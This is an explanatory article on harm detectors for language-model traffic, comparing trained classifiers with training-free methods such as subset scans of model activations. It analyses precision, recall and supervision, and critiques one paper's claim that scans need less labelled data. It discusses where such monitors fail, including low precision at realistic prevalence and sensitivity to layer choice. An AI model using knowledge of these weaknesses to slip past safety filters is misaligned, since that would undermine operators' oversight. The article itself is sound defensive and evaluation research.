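# Trained classifiers and training-free detectors for harmful content: data needs, generalisation and trade-offs

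## Harm detectors and the data they use

A harm detector is a program that checks whether a text contains harmful content, such as threats, abuse aimed at a group or instructions for making a weapon. Social media companies run detectors on posts. Companies that offer language models, the systems behind chatbots, run them on users' messages and the model's replies. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of these safeguards, reduce the detector's output to two values, allow and block. If the output is "block", the system replaces the model's answer with a refusal.

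Engineers build harm detectors in two broad ways. For a trained classifier, they collect texts labelled harmful or harmless and fit the classifier's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to those labels. A training-free detector measures how far a text deviates from harmless text, or uses an existing language model to judge the text, without being fitted to labelled harmful texts. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, give the usual reasons for avoiding labels: they are expensive to collect, some harms are rare, language keeps changing, and labelling exposes people to distressing material. Because training-free detectors avoid these labels, they are said to need less data. How far this is true depends on which data one counts, because both kinds of detector use data other than labelled harmful examples.

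### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors give a text a numerical score, which rises with how harmful or unusual the text appears, and flag the text if the score is above a fixed threshold. The trained classifier in Rateike and colleagues' experiments produces a score between 0 and 1, while one judge model in the experiments of *CourtGuard* (2026) returns a whole number from 1 to 10 with a reason. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that a score carries more information than a yes or no because it ranks texts, and that one can always derive a threshold from the scores afterwards.

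Lowering a detector's threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. Some systems let users make this trade-off by choosing a mode. Qwen3Guard, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), sorts texts into safe, unsafe and "Controversial", the last for texts whose safety depends on context or policy. Controversial texts count as unsafe in its strict mode and as safe in its loose mode.

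### What "harmful" means in practice

For a detector, a harmful text is one that violates a written policy. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers write these policies and how human or automated annotators apply them to individual texts. Policies differ between operators. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a report on a detector with 14 published categories of harm, states that its list "encodes one deployment policy" and is not a claim about harm in general. The categories include politics and religion, and the report advises operators with other policies to relabel their data.

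Annotators disagree even when they apply the same policy. Oesterling and colleagues separate three causes: an annotator misunderstands the task, the policy's wording leaves room for interpretation, or annotators hold different values. For instance, a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a teacher may quote some. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Human annotators reached 0.55 on 225 prompts in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), though the team had deliberately sampled borderline cases that a strong detector had got wrong. Pairs of automated judges scored between 0.47 and 0.66 in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026). When two careful annotators label a text differently, no detector can match both. Training-free detection has the same problem, because somebody still has to decide which texts count as harmless.

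The policy must also specify whether the label applies to the prompt or the response. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses from seven language models. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe, so blocking those prompts would have discarded mostly harmless text. A detector that recognises malicious prompts perfectly would therefore score very poorly if graded on detecting harmful responses.

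### Activations, layers and nodes

Some detectors analyse the text itself, while others analyse what happens inside a language model as it processes the text. The model passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. Each position in that list is called a node.

Rateike and colleagues' test data includes the false statement "Surrey is a city in Kenya". They put it into BERT, an early language model with 12 layers of 768 nodes, and recorded layer 10's 768 activations at a summary position that BERT adds in front of every text. The true sentence "Nakuru is a city in Kenya" gives another 768 values at the same nodes. If false sentences push certain nodes unusually high or low, a detector can pick up the difference. The team also used OPT, a larger model with 32 layers of 4,096 nodes. False statements about cities are not harmful in the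 policy sense, but the paper applies the same method to toxic web text and stereotypes.

Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model normally lack. The four comparison detectors in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) classify raw text, so they don't need this access.

### Five kinds of data

Labelled harmful examples are texts that a person or a model has marked as violating the policy. Rateike and colleagues trained their classifier on 1,739 false statements, which served as the harmful examples. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a detector trained on WildGuardTrain, a labelled public dataset, and GPT-4.1 generated the harm categories for the unsafe texts.

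A classifier needs labelled harmless examples as well as harmful ones, because training finds a boundary between the two. Rateike and colleagues' harmless examples were 1,688 true statements.

A reference set is a collection of texts that the operator assumes to be harmless and against which the detector compares new texts. Rateike and colleagues used 1,500 true statements. The same texts could serve as harmless examples in a labelled dataset, but a reference set needs no harmful texts alongside them. A person or an automatic tool must still check that the texts are harmless. For their toxicity test, Rateike and colleagues relied on an existing automatic harm detector, Perspective API, and included only web texts that it had rated below 0.3 for toxicity. Ruff and colleagues consider data that is entirely and confidently known to be normal rather rare in practice.

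Unlabelled traffic is whatever users and models have written, unsorted. It costs almost nothing to collect, but it contains some harmful texts. Ruff and colleagues write its distribution as a mixture,

P = (1 − η) P⁺ + η P⁻,

where P⁺ is the distribution of normal texts, P⁻ that of anomalous ones and η the contamination rate. If η is 0.02, a log of 10,000 texts holds about 200 harmful ones. A detector that takes the log as its standard of harmlessness will tend to accept texts like those 200.

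The fifth kind of data is used to choose the threshold, the layer and other settings, so a training-free detector can depend on labelled harmful examples even if none of its parameters are fitted to them. Some of this work needs only harmless texts. An operator who scores 1,000 of them and sets the threshold so that 50 lie above it can expect to flag about 5% of similar harmless texts in use. But estimating how many harmful texts the detector will miss requires labelled harmful examples. One of Rateike and colleagues' methods removes the group of texts it has found and searches again. They report three rounds because three performed best, a comparison that also requires labels. For operators without labels, they propose stopping when the anomaly score drops.

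### Degrees of supervision

Researchers sort detectors by which of these data go into building them.

| Degree of supervision | Data that go into the detector |
|---|---|
| Supervised | Labelled harmful and labelled harmless examples |
| Semi-supervised | Mostly unlabelled texts, with a few labelled examples |
| Weakly supervised | A reference set assumed harmless, and no labelled harmful examples |
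| Unsupervised | Unlabelled texts only |

Supervised detection is ordinary classification, and *ADBench* (2022), a benchmark of anomaly detectors, expresses doubt that any specialised algorithms exist for it. The table uses Ruff and colleagues' definitions of supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised detection, and Rateike and colleagues' definition of "weakly supervised".

Other papers use these terms differently, so their results are easy to misread. The survey *Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) uses "weakly supervised" for learning from labels that are incomplete, inexact or inaccurate, for example when people have labelled only some of the anomalies. In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026), Yao, Hou and colleagues follow that usage and reserve "semi-supervised" for learning from clean normal samples. In *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019),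 Ruff and colleagues had already noted that "semi-supervised" covers two different settings. They find the term confusing for learning from normal data alone, which they regard as effectively unsupervised because nobody can be certain that the data are clean. A detector with only a harmless reference set is therefore weakly supervised to Rateike and colleagues, semi-supervised to Yao and colleagues, and more or less unsupervised to Ruff and colleagues. Yao and colleagues' results for "weakly supervised" methods mostly concern detectors trained with some labelled anomalies, so they cannot be assumed to apply to Rateike and colleagues' method.

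### The families of detector

The two main families of trained classifier are guard models and probes. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained on a language model's activations without changing the model.

There are three kinds of training-free detector. A subset scan searches a batch of texts for the group of texts and nodes whose activations together deviate most from those of a reference set. A one-class detector scores each text separately by its distance from a reference set of harmless texts. A prompted judge is a general language model that, without further training, uses a written policy to classify a text as harmful or not.

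A "training-free" detector learns from no labelled harmful examples, but it may still be trained on other data. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* describes a one-class method, Deep SVDD, that trains a neural network φ without labelled anomalies to map normal data close to a centre c. The score of a new item x is its distance from the centre, ‖φ(x) − c‖.

Prompted judges fit none of the four degrees of supervision well. Their operators supply a policy and no examples. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), language models without any fine-tuning performed competitively at labelling harmful posts about US elections. However, a language model's developers may have used many labelled judgements to train it. Oesterling and colleagues list reward signals during training among the uses of safety annotations.

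The distinction between guard models and prompted judges has also become less clear, because some guard models now follow a written policy supplied at the time of use. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents two models that interpret whatever policy the developer supplies. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a system with more than 80 built-in types of risk, whose rules an operator can narrow, widen or add to at the time of use. Engineers fine-tuned both systems for safety classification, which makes them guard models, but an operator with a new policy can start by writing it down before labelling any data.

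### Measuring a detector

Rateike and colleagues ran their main tests on batches of 800 texts, 80 of them anomalous. Suppose a batch of that size contains 80 harmful texts, and a detector flags 100 texts, 40 of them correctly.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 660 | 700 |
| Total | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Prevalence is the share of all texts that are harmful (here 80/800 = 10%). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful (40/100 = 40%). The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful texts that the detector flags (40/80 = 50%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags (60/720 = 8.3%).

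The same 60 mistakes look far worse in precision than in the false-positive rate, because they make up 60% of the flags but only 8.3% of the harmless texts. Accuracy, the share of all texts that the detector sorts correctly, is even less helpful when harm is rare. In this example it is 700/800 = 87.5%, and a detector that never flags anything would reach 90%.

All these figures are for one threshold. Researchers compare detectors across thresholds using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The batch contains 80 × 720 = 57,600 such pairs. If the harmful text scores higher in 51,840 of them, AUROC is 0.9. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. AUROC does not depend on prevalence. It measures only the ranking, so a high value does not guarantee that anyone has found a good threshold.

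Precision depends on prevalence. A detector that flags each text at random with probability q flags, on average, 80q harmful and 720q harmless texts, so its precision is 80q/800q = 10%, the same as the prevalence. Its true-positive and false-positive rates both equal q. The detector in the table has a precision of 40%, four times that of chance. In a test set where half the texts are harmful, 40% would be worse than chance. In real traffic, where harm may be much rarer than 10%, the same detector would have a lower precision.

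Published results need to be compared with what random flagging would achieve. On layer 10 of BERT, the probe in Rateike and colleagues' experiments found 73% of the false statements, the highest recall of the methods they compared. But it flagged about 74% of all sentences, and its precision was 9.9%, the same as random flagging would have achieved. Their two scans had similar precision on that layer, at 9.1% and 11.4%. In the toxicity test on the same layer, the precision of a single two-sided scan rose from 12% to 57% when the researchers raised the share of toxic texts from 10% to 50%. The precision of random flagging would have risen from 10% to 50%.

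## How a subset scan finds an anomalous group

A subset scan looks for a group of unusual texts instead of judging each text separately. This makes sense if the harmful texts in a batch resemble each other. Each text may be too close to normal to stand out alone, but a small deviation that many texts share at the same nodes is less likely to be due to chance.

### Origins in disease surveillance

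The search method comes from public health. *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* (Neill, 2012) aims to find disease outbreaks early, and gives the example of a 20% rise in fever cases at three local hospitals. The rise may be too small to notice at any single hospital and may disappear in the citywide total, so a detector has to consider groups of hospitals.

*Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection* (McFowland, Speakman and Neill, 2013) extended the search to any table of records and attributes. One example is a table of container shipments that lists country of origin, commodity and weight. If smugglers hollow out pineapples and fill them with drugs, several shipments of pineapples from one country will be slightly too heavy. The scan looks for both the group of shipments and the attributes on which they are unusual. *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous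 Quantile Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2018) uses the same kind of search to find the people a treatment affects most.

In a scan of a neural network, the inputs serve as the records and the nodes as the attributes. Cintas, Speakman and colleagues scanned the activations of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, to find images that an attacker had altered slightly to fool a classifier (*Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error*, 2020). Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues did the same for altered speech recordings (*Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, 2020). Both teams scored one input at a time, so they searched only over nodes. *Towards creativity characterization of generative models via group-based subset scanning* (2021) describes a search over groups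 of inputs as well as nodes, and Rateike and colleagues adapted this kind of group scan to language models.

### From activations to p-values

Activations at different nodes are hard to compare, because a value of 3 may be ordinary at one node and extreme at another. The scan therefore replaces each activation with a number based on its rank among the reference values at the same node. With B reference texts, the empirical p-value of a test text at a node is

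p = (1 + number of reference values at least as large) / (1 + B).

If 14 of the 1,500 true statements in Rateike and colleagues' reference set have an activation at a given node at least as large as the test sentence's, p = 15/1501, or about 0.01. If none does, p = 1/1501. Without the 1 added to both counts, p would be zero, which would wrongly imply that harmless texts can never produce such a value. A batch of 800 sentences and a layer of 4,096 nodes give about 3.3 million p-values, one for each sentence at each node.

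Low p-values are evidence of an anomaly only because harmless texts produce them at a known rate. If a harmless test sentence comes from the same source as the 1,500 reference sentences, its activation is equally likely to take any of the 1,501 places in the combined ranking. Its p-value is therefore uniformly distributed over 1/1501, 2/1501 and so on up to 1. About 5% of such p-values fall below 0.05, and about half fall below 0.5.

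This holds for any distribution of activations, which matters because Cintas and colleagues found that activations within some layers were highly skewed or had two peaks. When Rateike and colleagues plotted the p-values for layer 20 of OPT, those of true statements were roughly uniform and those of false statements clearly were not. It holds only if the harmless test texts come from the same source as the reference set, because harmless texts on a new topic may also have unusual activations.

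Equal activations need special treatment. Many network layers, including those that Akinwande and colleagues scanned, set negative activations to zero, so many texts can have the same activation at a node. If 1,000 reference values are positive and 500 are zero, the formula gives p = 1 to every text with a zero, although a third of the reference texts also have a zero there. *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that treating ties this way biases p-values upwards. McFowland and colleagues instead calculate a range, here from 1000/1501 to 1, and show that drawing a p-value at random from it restores the uniform distribution for large reference sets. Rateike and colleagues also draw at random from a range.

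### Scoring a group

A group consists of some of the sentences and some of the nodes. Let N be the number of p-values in the group, α a chosen significance level, and N_α the number of p-values below α. A group from harmless texts should have about αN p-values below α, so the scan looks for groups where N_α is much larger than αN.

Rateike and colleagues mainly use the Higher Criticism score:

|N_α − αN| / √(αN(1 − α)).

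The numerator is the surplus of low p-values over the expected number. The denominator is the standard deviation of the number of low p-values if the p-values are independent. The absolute value would also give high scores to groups with fewer low p-values than expected, but the scan searches for groups where N_α is greater than αN.

The alternative is the Berk-Jones score. With x = N_α/N, the share of p-values below α, it is

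N × [x ln(x/α) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − α))].

This measures how much better the data fit a distribution with extra p-values below α than a uniform one.

In this example, three sentences have 100 nodes each and α is 0.05. Sentence 1 has 20 p-values below α, sentence 2 has 12 and sentence 3 has 5, the number expected for a harmless sentence.

| Group | N | N_α | Expected (αN) | Higher Criticism | Berk-Jones |
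|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 6.88 | 13.98 |
| Sentences 1 and 2 | 200 | 32 | 10 | 7.14 | 16.55 |
| Sentences 1, 2 and 3 | 300 | 37 | 15 | 5.83 | 12.28 |

The first two sentences together have the highest score, so the scan returns them. Adding sentence 2 raises the surplus from 15 to 22, which outweighs the larger standard deviation. Adding sentence 3 leaves the surplus at 22 and increases the standard deviation again. The two scores have different scales, so they are comparable only by which group ranks first under each.

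In this example, Higher Criticism and Berk-Jones rank the same group first, but Higher Criticism tends to favour smaller groups. If sentence 1 had 30 low p-values and sentence 2 had 14, Higher Criticism would be 11.47 for sentence 1 alone and 11.03 for the pair, so the scan would return only sentence 1. Berk-Jones would be 32.4 for sentence 1 and 34.4 for the pair, so the scan would return both. Higher Criticism rises faster as the share of low p-values grows, and adding a less extreme sentence lowers that share.

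Rateike and colleagues chose Higher Criticism because they expected anomalous texts to be rare. In their experiments, it differed little from Berk-Jones, and neither statistic always flagged more texts. On a batch with 80% toxic web texts, four rounds of a two-tailed scan flagged 70% of the texts with Berk-Jones and 64% with Higher Criticism. When they combined a left-tailed and a right-tailed scan, Higher Criticism flagged 16.4% and Berk-Jones 15.6%.

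The scan also needs a value for α. Rateike and colleagues try ten values from 0.05 to 0.5 and keep the highest score. A low α suits a group with a few very extreme activations, while a high α can detect a mild shift across many nodes.

Neither score gives a reliable probability that a group arose by chance. Nodes in the same layer often respond to the same features of a text, so their p-values are not independent. The expected number of low p-values is still αN, but the actual number can have a larger standard deviation than the one in the formula. A group that scores 7.14 may therefore be fewer than seven true standard deviations from normal. McFowland and colleagues acknowledge that the p-values may not be independent, but use the score because it is simple and quick to compute.

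### Searching without trying every group

Three sentences can form seven groups, and the table lists scores for only three of them. With 800 sentences there are about 2^800 possible groups, a number with 241 digits, so no computer could score them all.

Neill's solution uses a property called linear-time subset scanning. The scan first sorts the sentences by priority, which here means the share of each sentence's p-values below α. It then scores only the leading groups: the first sentence, the first two, the first three and so on. 800 sentences therefore give 800 groups for each value of α. If the property holds, one of these groups has the highest score of any possible group.

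In this table of p-values, all groups of two sentences have the same N and the same expected count, so the pair with the most low p-values has the largest surplus. Sentences 1 and 3 together have 25 low p-values and a score of 4.87, whereas sentences 1 and 2 have 32 and a score of 7.14. The best pair must therefore be the first two sentences in the sorted list. The same reasoning applies to groups of any other size, so the scan needs to score only one group of each size.

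Disease surveillance required a more general proof, because hospitals and districts differ in size. In Neill's example, one location has 30 cases where 5 were expected, and another has 100 where 50 were expected. The first has higher priority because its ratio of actual to expected cases is 6, compared with 2 for the second. But replacing the second with the first can lower a group's score, because the second contributes more cases. Neill instead proves that if the best group includes a lower-priority location and leaves out a higher-priority one, either removing the former or adding the latter gives a score at least as high. Repeating these changes produces a leading group without lowering the score.

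### Alternating between sentences and nodes

The shortcut finds the best sentences for a fixed set of nodes. It also finds the best nodes for a fixed set of sentences, if the scan sorts the nodes by the share of those sentences that have a low p-value at each node. It cannot find both at once, so Rateike and colleagues start with a random selection and optimise the two in turn until the score stops rising.

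In the example, the first step chose sentences 1 and 2 using all 100 nodes. Suppose that 10 nodes have low p-values in both sentences, 10 only in sentence 1 and 2 only in sentence 2. The second step drops the other 78 nodes because they have no low p-values in either sentence. The remaining 22 nodes give 44 p-values. Of these, 32 are low, compared with an expected 2.2, and the score rises from 7.14 to 20.61.

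The scan then rechecks the sentences using only those 22 nodes. Sentence 1 has 20 low p-values there and sentence 2 has 12. Dropping sentence 2 would reduce the score to 18.49, and adding sentence 3 would reduce it to 16.77 if that sentence has one low p-value. The selection therefore stays the same and the search ends.

Each step finds the best selection of either texts or nodes while the other stays fixed, so the score never falls. But the search can end at a local optimum, a group that neither step can improve even though a better one exists. This can happen when a batch contains two kinds of anomaly that affect different nodes. If the random starting selection consists mostly of nodes that respond to the first kind, the search may settle on texts with that anomaly, even if texts with the second would score higher.

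The usual remedy is to run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. McFowland and colleagues found that 50 restarts very probably came close to the best possible group on their customs, health and network data. Each search took fewer than three rounds on average. They could guarantee the best group only by trying every subset of attributes, which is impossible for a layer with 4,096 nodes. A scan of a language model may therefore miss the best group.

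The search is fast enough for large batches. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) reports that scanning one layer of an image network on a desktop computer took 62 seconds for one image and 249 seconds for 1,000 images.

### Deviations in both directions

The p-value formula above is right-tailed, so it gives a low p-value only when an activation is unusually high. If 14 of the 1,500 reference values lie below a test activation and 1,486 lie above it, the right-tailed p-value is 1487/1501, or 0.99. The activation is as unusual as the one in the earlier example, but in a right-tailed scan it counts as a sign that the text is normal. A left-tailed p-value, which counts the reference values at or below the activation, would be about 0.01.

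Akinwande and colleagues' right-tailed scan may have run into this problem. On one layer of a speech recogniser, it separated altered recordings from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.982. On another layer, the AUROC was 0.038, meaning that altered recordings nearly always scored lower than clean ones. A reduction in that layer's activations caused by the alterations could explain this, but the paper does not investigate the cause.

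Rateike and colleagues observed that activations in language models shift in both directions, and they propose two ways to deal with this. The first, scanLR, runs a left-tailed scan and a right-tailed scan separately and flags every sentence that either returns. In a toxicity test with 10% toxic texts, the left scan found 38% of them, the right scan 39% and the union 48%, while precision stayed at about 15% to 16%. Combining the scans helps less when their results overlap more. On batches with 50% false statements, each scan found about a quarter of them and so did the union, so the two scans must have found almost the same sentences. The scans identified them through entirely different nodes, which means that these sentences had unusually high activations at some nodes and unusually low activations at others.

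A sentence like that is at a disadvantage in scanLR, because each scan counts only some of its unusual nodes. The second method, scan2, uses two-tailed p-values, which are low for an activation at either extreme, so all the unusual nodes count towards one score. But a two-tailed test is less sensitive to a shift in a single direction. Under the common definition, the two-tailed p-value is twice the smaller one-tailed value, so an activation with p = 0.01 on one side would get 0.02.

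The scan2 method also searches again after removing each group it finds, and it flags the sentences from all rounds. Repeating the search helps when anomalous texts deviate at different nodes, because the first group may contain only one kind of anomaly. But later rounds have fewer anomalies left to find. On OPT's layer 24, with 10% false statements in the batch, the first round flagged about 5% of the sentences, with an average precision of 81%. After five rounds, the method had flagged 85% of the batch and precision had fallen to 11%, barely above chance.

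### What the scan returns

A scan returns a set of sentences, a set of nodes and one score for the whole group. Rateike and colleagues hope that the nodes could guide later fine-tuning by showing which parts of a model encode a harmful pattern, but the nodes are more specific for some datasets than for others. When 20% of the texts in the batch were anomalous, the first round of scan2 returned 7% of the nodes in OPT's layer 24 for false statements but 65% for toxic texts, which is too many to give much indication of where to intervene.

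The scan does not score individual sentences in the group, and whether it flags a sentence depends on the rest of the batch. In the first example, the scan with Higher Criticism included a sentence with 12 low p-values because it added to a group with 20. In the second, it left out a sentence with 14 low p-values because the other sentence had 30. An operator who scans the same text in two batches may get different results.

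The scan returns a group even when every text is harmless, because some group always has the highest score. Sentence 3 in the example is ordinary, as 5 of its 100 p-values are low and 5 are expected to be. But if the scan keeps only those five nodes, 5 p-values are low where 0.25 would be expected, and the score is 9.75. This is higher than the 7.14 of sentences 1 and 2 before the scan selected any nodes. McFowland and colleagues warn that searching so many groups produces large scores by chance, and suggest comparing the result with scores from harmless batches of the same size.

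## The argument that a scan needs less data than a classifier

The claim that a subset scan needs less data than a trained classifier comes from an appendix to Rateike and colleagues' paper. They make the argument in a few sentences, which amount to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A classifier needs labelled anomalous examples.
2. It needs a large number of them.
3. A scan needs none, because it has no training phase.
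4. A scan detects anomalous texts about as well as a classifier does.
5. A scan is therefore more data-efficient.

A trained classifier needs labelled anomalous examples by definition. The argument therefore depends on how many examples the classifier needs, whether a scan works without any, and whether the two detect equally well.

This would matter in practice because some harms are rare. If 1% of texts are harmful, an annotator would have to read about 174,000 randomly chosen texts to find 1,739 harmful ones, the number of false statements in Rateike and colleagues' training set. Their other motives, changing language and distress to annotators, apply again with each new round of labelling. A reference set of harmless texts avoids most of these problems, but it also becomes outdated as new slang appears in harmless messages.

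The paper's main experiment has none of these difficulties because it uses false statements about cities, which are easy to produce in any number and upset nobody. The experiment can show how well a scan detects such statements, but not how much labour a scan saves on real harms.

### The experiment on false statements

The statements come from a dataset by Azaria and Mitchell (2023), who had used it to train classifiers on language models' activations. It covers six topics, each with equal numbers of true and false statements. Rateike and colleagues drew ten test batches of 800 statements about cities, each containing 80 false ones, and gave the scan 1,500 true statements about cities as its reference set. They trained the classifier on 1,739 false and 1,688 true statements about inventions, chemical elements, animals and scientific facts, and none about cities.

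The classifier follows Azaria and Mitchell's design. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained a neural network with three hidden layers for five passes through the data, without tuning its settings. With OPT's 4,096 activations as input, such a network has about 1.1 million parameters.

The table gives the results for OPT. ScanLR combines a left-tailed and a right-tailed scan, and scan2 combines three rounds of a two-tailed scan. The last column is calculated from the reported recall and the share of the batch that each method flagged. It is approximate because the published figures are rounded means over ten batches.

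| Layer | Method | Precision | Recall | True statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Classifier | 33.0% | 74.2% | 17% |
| 20 | scanLR | 45.0% | 60.5% | 8% |
| 20 | scan2 | 16.0% | 73.4% | 45% |
| 24 | Classifier | 27.4% | 75.2% | 22% |
| 24 | scanLR | 69.3% | 41.8% | 4% |
| 24 | scan2 | 14.9% | 68.5% | 45% |

On layer 24, scanLR flagged about 61 statements in an average batch, of which 33 were false. The classifier flagged 220, of which 60 were false. An operator with only enough reviewers for 60 statements per batch would prefer the scan, while one who most needs to avoid missing false statements would prefer the classifier. On both layers, Scan2 found slightly fewer false statements than the classifier and flagged at least twice as many true ones. Only scanLR's results therefore support the claim that a scan detects about as well as the classifier.

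ScanLR's published precision of 69.3% is less reliable than it appears. If 33 of the 61 flagged statements were false, overall precision was about 55%. The published figure is higher because it averages the precisions of ten batches, giving a batch with few flags as much weight as a batch with many. Precision also varied greatly between batches, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

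Another table in the same paper gives scanLR a precision of only 19.1% and a recall of 46.2% on batches with 10% false statements. The table does not name the layer, but two of its other rows are identical to results that the authors report elsewhere for layer 24. On these figures, the scan flagged about 27% of the true statements, so the classifier found more false statements and wrongly flagged fewer true ones. The authors do not explain the difference. The search may have selected the false statements in some batches and a group of true ones in others. The right-tailed scan's precision in that table averaged 46%, with a standard deviation of 37 points, which would fit this explanation.

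The comparison also puts the classifier at a disadvantage. The scan's reference statements were about cities, like the test statements, whereas the classifier was tested on a topic absent from its training data. Matching a classifier on an unfamiliar topic is a weaker result than matching one trained for the task. Rateike and colleagues acknowledge that Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had raised doubts about whether classifiers of this kind generalise. They also describe a second classifier, trained on 989 false and 989 true statements about cities, but report no results for it.

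The results also cover the classifier at only one threshold. It was trained on a dataset in which half the statements were false. An operator who expects 10% to be false could raise the threshold, which would reduce both false alarms and recall. But for the scan, the authors had chosen a scoring function suited to rare anomalies. Without an AUROC or results at other thresholds, we can't tell whether the classifier could also have found 42% of the false statements while flagging only 4% of the true ones.

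The scan does much better when more of the batch is false. With 50% false statements, scan2 had a precision of 78% and a recall of 75% on layer 24. After two rounds, it had found 51% of the false statements without flagging any true ones in any of the ten batches. The paper reports no classifier results for such batches, but a classifier judges each statement separately, so its true-positive rate of 75% and false-positive rate of 22% should stay the same. Its precision would then be 77%. The scan therefore detects false statements about as well as this classifier when they make up a large part of the batch.

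### Counting the examples

Rateike and colleagues support their conclusion by counting the anomalous texts each method uses. The classifier used 1,819, with 1,739 in training and 80 in the test batch. They argue that the scan would need only 720, even if 90% of its test batch were anomalous.

Such a batch is possible in an audit, the setting they have in mind, because the auditors assemble the test texts themselves to find out whether a model's activations encode a certain pattern. But they can make a batch 90% anomalous only if they already know which texts are anomalous, and then they have 720 labelled examples. A platform that scans its users' messages needs no such labels, but it cannot choose what share of the messages is anomalous, and the scan was much less reliable when that share was 10%. The premise that a scan detects as well as a classifier therefore has better support in the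 audit, where the auditors already have labelled examples.

The count also leaves out all the normal texts. With these included, the scan uses 2,300 texts (1,500 for reference and 800 for testing) and the classifier uses 4,227 (3,427 for training and 800 for testing). The classifier's total is then 1.8 times the scan's, instead of 2.5 times. Comparing these totals is not fair either, because normal texts are usually easier to collect than harmful ones.

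A more serious problem is that the experiment does not show that the classifier needed 1,739 false statements. Testing this would have required training it on, say, 50, 200 and 800 examples and plotting a learning curve, which shows how performance changes with the amount of training data. The paper reports no such curve. It lists 3,426 statements in the four training topics and 3,427 in the training set, so the training set evidently included every available statement, and the figure of 1,739 reflects the size of the dataset. If the topics had contained twice as many statements, the same comparison would have made the scan look about twice as efficient.

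The authors' plans for other data show how arbitrary the count is. They describe a stereotype classifier trained on only 208 stereotypical sentences. The test batches have 400 sentences, so the classifier's total would be 208 + 40 = 248 at 10% prevalence, while the scan's would be 360 at 90% prevalence. Counted this way, the classifier needs less data than the scan. The authors report no results for this classifier, so it may have performed badly, but they don't show that a good one would need more examples.

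Choosing the scan's layer and number of rounds also requires labels. Finding that scanLR had its highest precision on layer 24 required checking the flagged statements against the labels. Earlier work with labelled statements had pointed to layer 20. The best layer also differs between models. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), true and false statements were furthest apart on layer 13 of 32 in Mistral-7B.

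Other training-free detectors have the same difficulty. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) includes a detector that models Mistral's normal activations as a mixture of Gaussian distributions. On a subtraction task, its AUROC averaged 0.898 across layers but reached 1.000 on layer 19.

Choosing settings takes far fewer labels than Rateike and colleagues used for training. With 50 labelled harmful texts, an operator can estimate a detector's recall to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to rule out the worst layers. But the operator could also train a small classifier on those 50 texts, so a fair test would compare the scan with that classifier.

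### Toxic text and stereotypes

Rateike and colleagues also tested their scans on toxic web text and on stereotypes, which are closer to what harm detectors look for. They report no classifier results for either because, they say, they lacked a suitable dataset from a different source. These tests therefore cannot show whether a scan detects harmful content as well as a classifier. They do describe classifiers trained on the same kind of data as the test, including one for toxicity with 1,642 toxic and 2,000 harmless texts, but none of their tables contains the results.

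The toxicity test should have been fairly easy because it contained few borderline cases. The harmless texts had an automatic toxicity score below 0.3 and the toxic ones above 0.7. The authors left out the texts between these limits, which make up about half of the original dataset.

The next table shows how the results on OPT's layer 24 change with prevalence. The last column is again an approximate conversion from the reported means.

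| Test | Prevalence | Precision | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, scan2 | 10% | 12.7% | 58% | 44% |
| Toxicity, scan2 | 20% | 25.2% | 60% | 44% |
| Toxicity, scan2 | 50% | 59.9% | 63% | 43% |
| Toxicity, scan2 | 90% | 92.9% | 64% | 45% |
| Stereotypes, scanLR | 10% | 9.7% | 38% | 39% |
| Stereotypes, scanLR | 20% | 26.6% | 61% | 41% |
| Stereotypes, scanLR | 50% | 87.8% | 93% | 13% |
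| Stereotypes, scanLR | 90% | 98.7% | 94% | 13% |

For toxicity, precision rises from 12.7% to 59.9% as prevalence rises from 10% to 50%, but nearly all of the increase comes from the larger share of toxic texts in the batch. The scan hardly gets better at distinguishing toxic texts from harmless ones. If it had kept flagging 58% of toxic and 44% of harmless texts, as it did at 10% prevalence, its precision at 50% prevalence would have been about 57%.

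The authors read these results more favourably. To illustrate that their method works well when anomalous texts are plentiful, they cite four rounds of scan2 with the Berk-Jones score on batches in which 90% of the texts are toxic. They give the precision as 0.9727 in the text and 0.927 in the table, and the other figures are consistent with 0.927. Flagging texts at random would give a precision of 0.9. The scan flagged 74% of the toxic texts, but also about 53% of the harmless ones.

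ScanLR was more selective. On layer 28 at 10% prevalence, it flagged 48% of toxic texts and about 23% of harmless ones. This gave it the best precision in the toxicity test at that prevalence, but more than four out of five flagged texts were still harmless.

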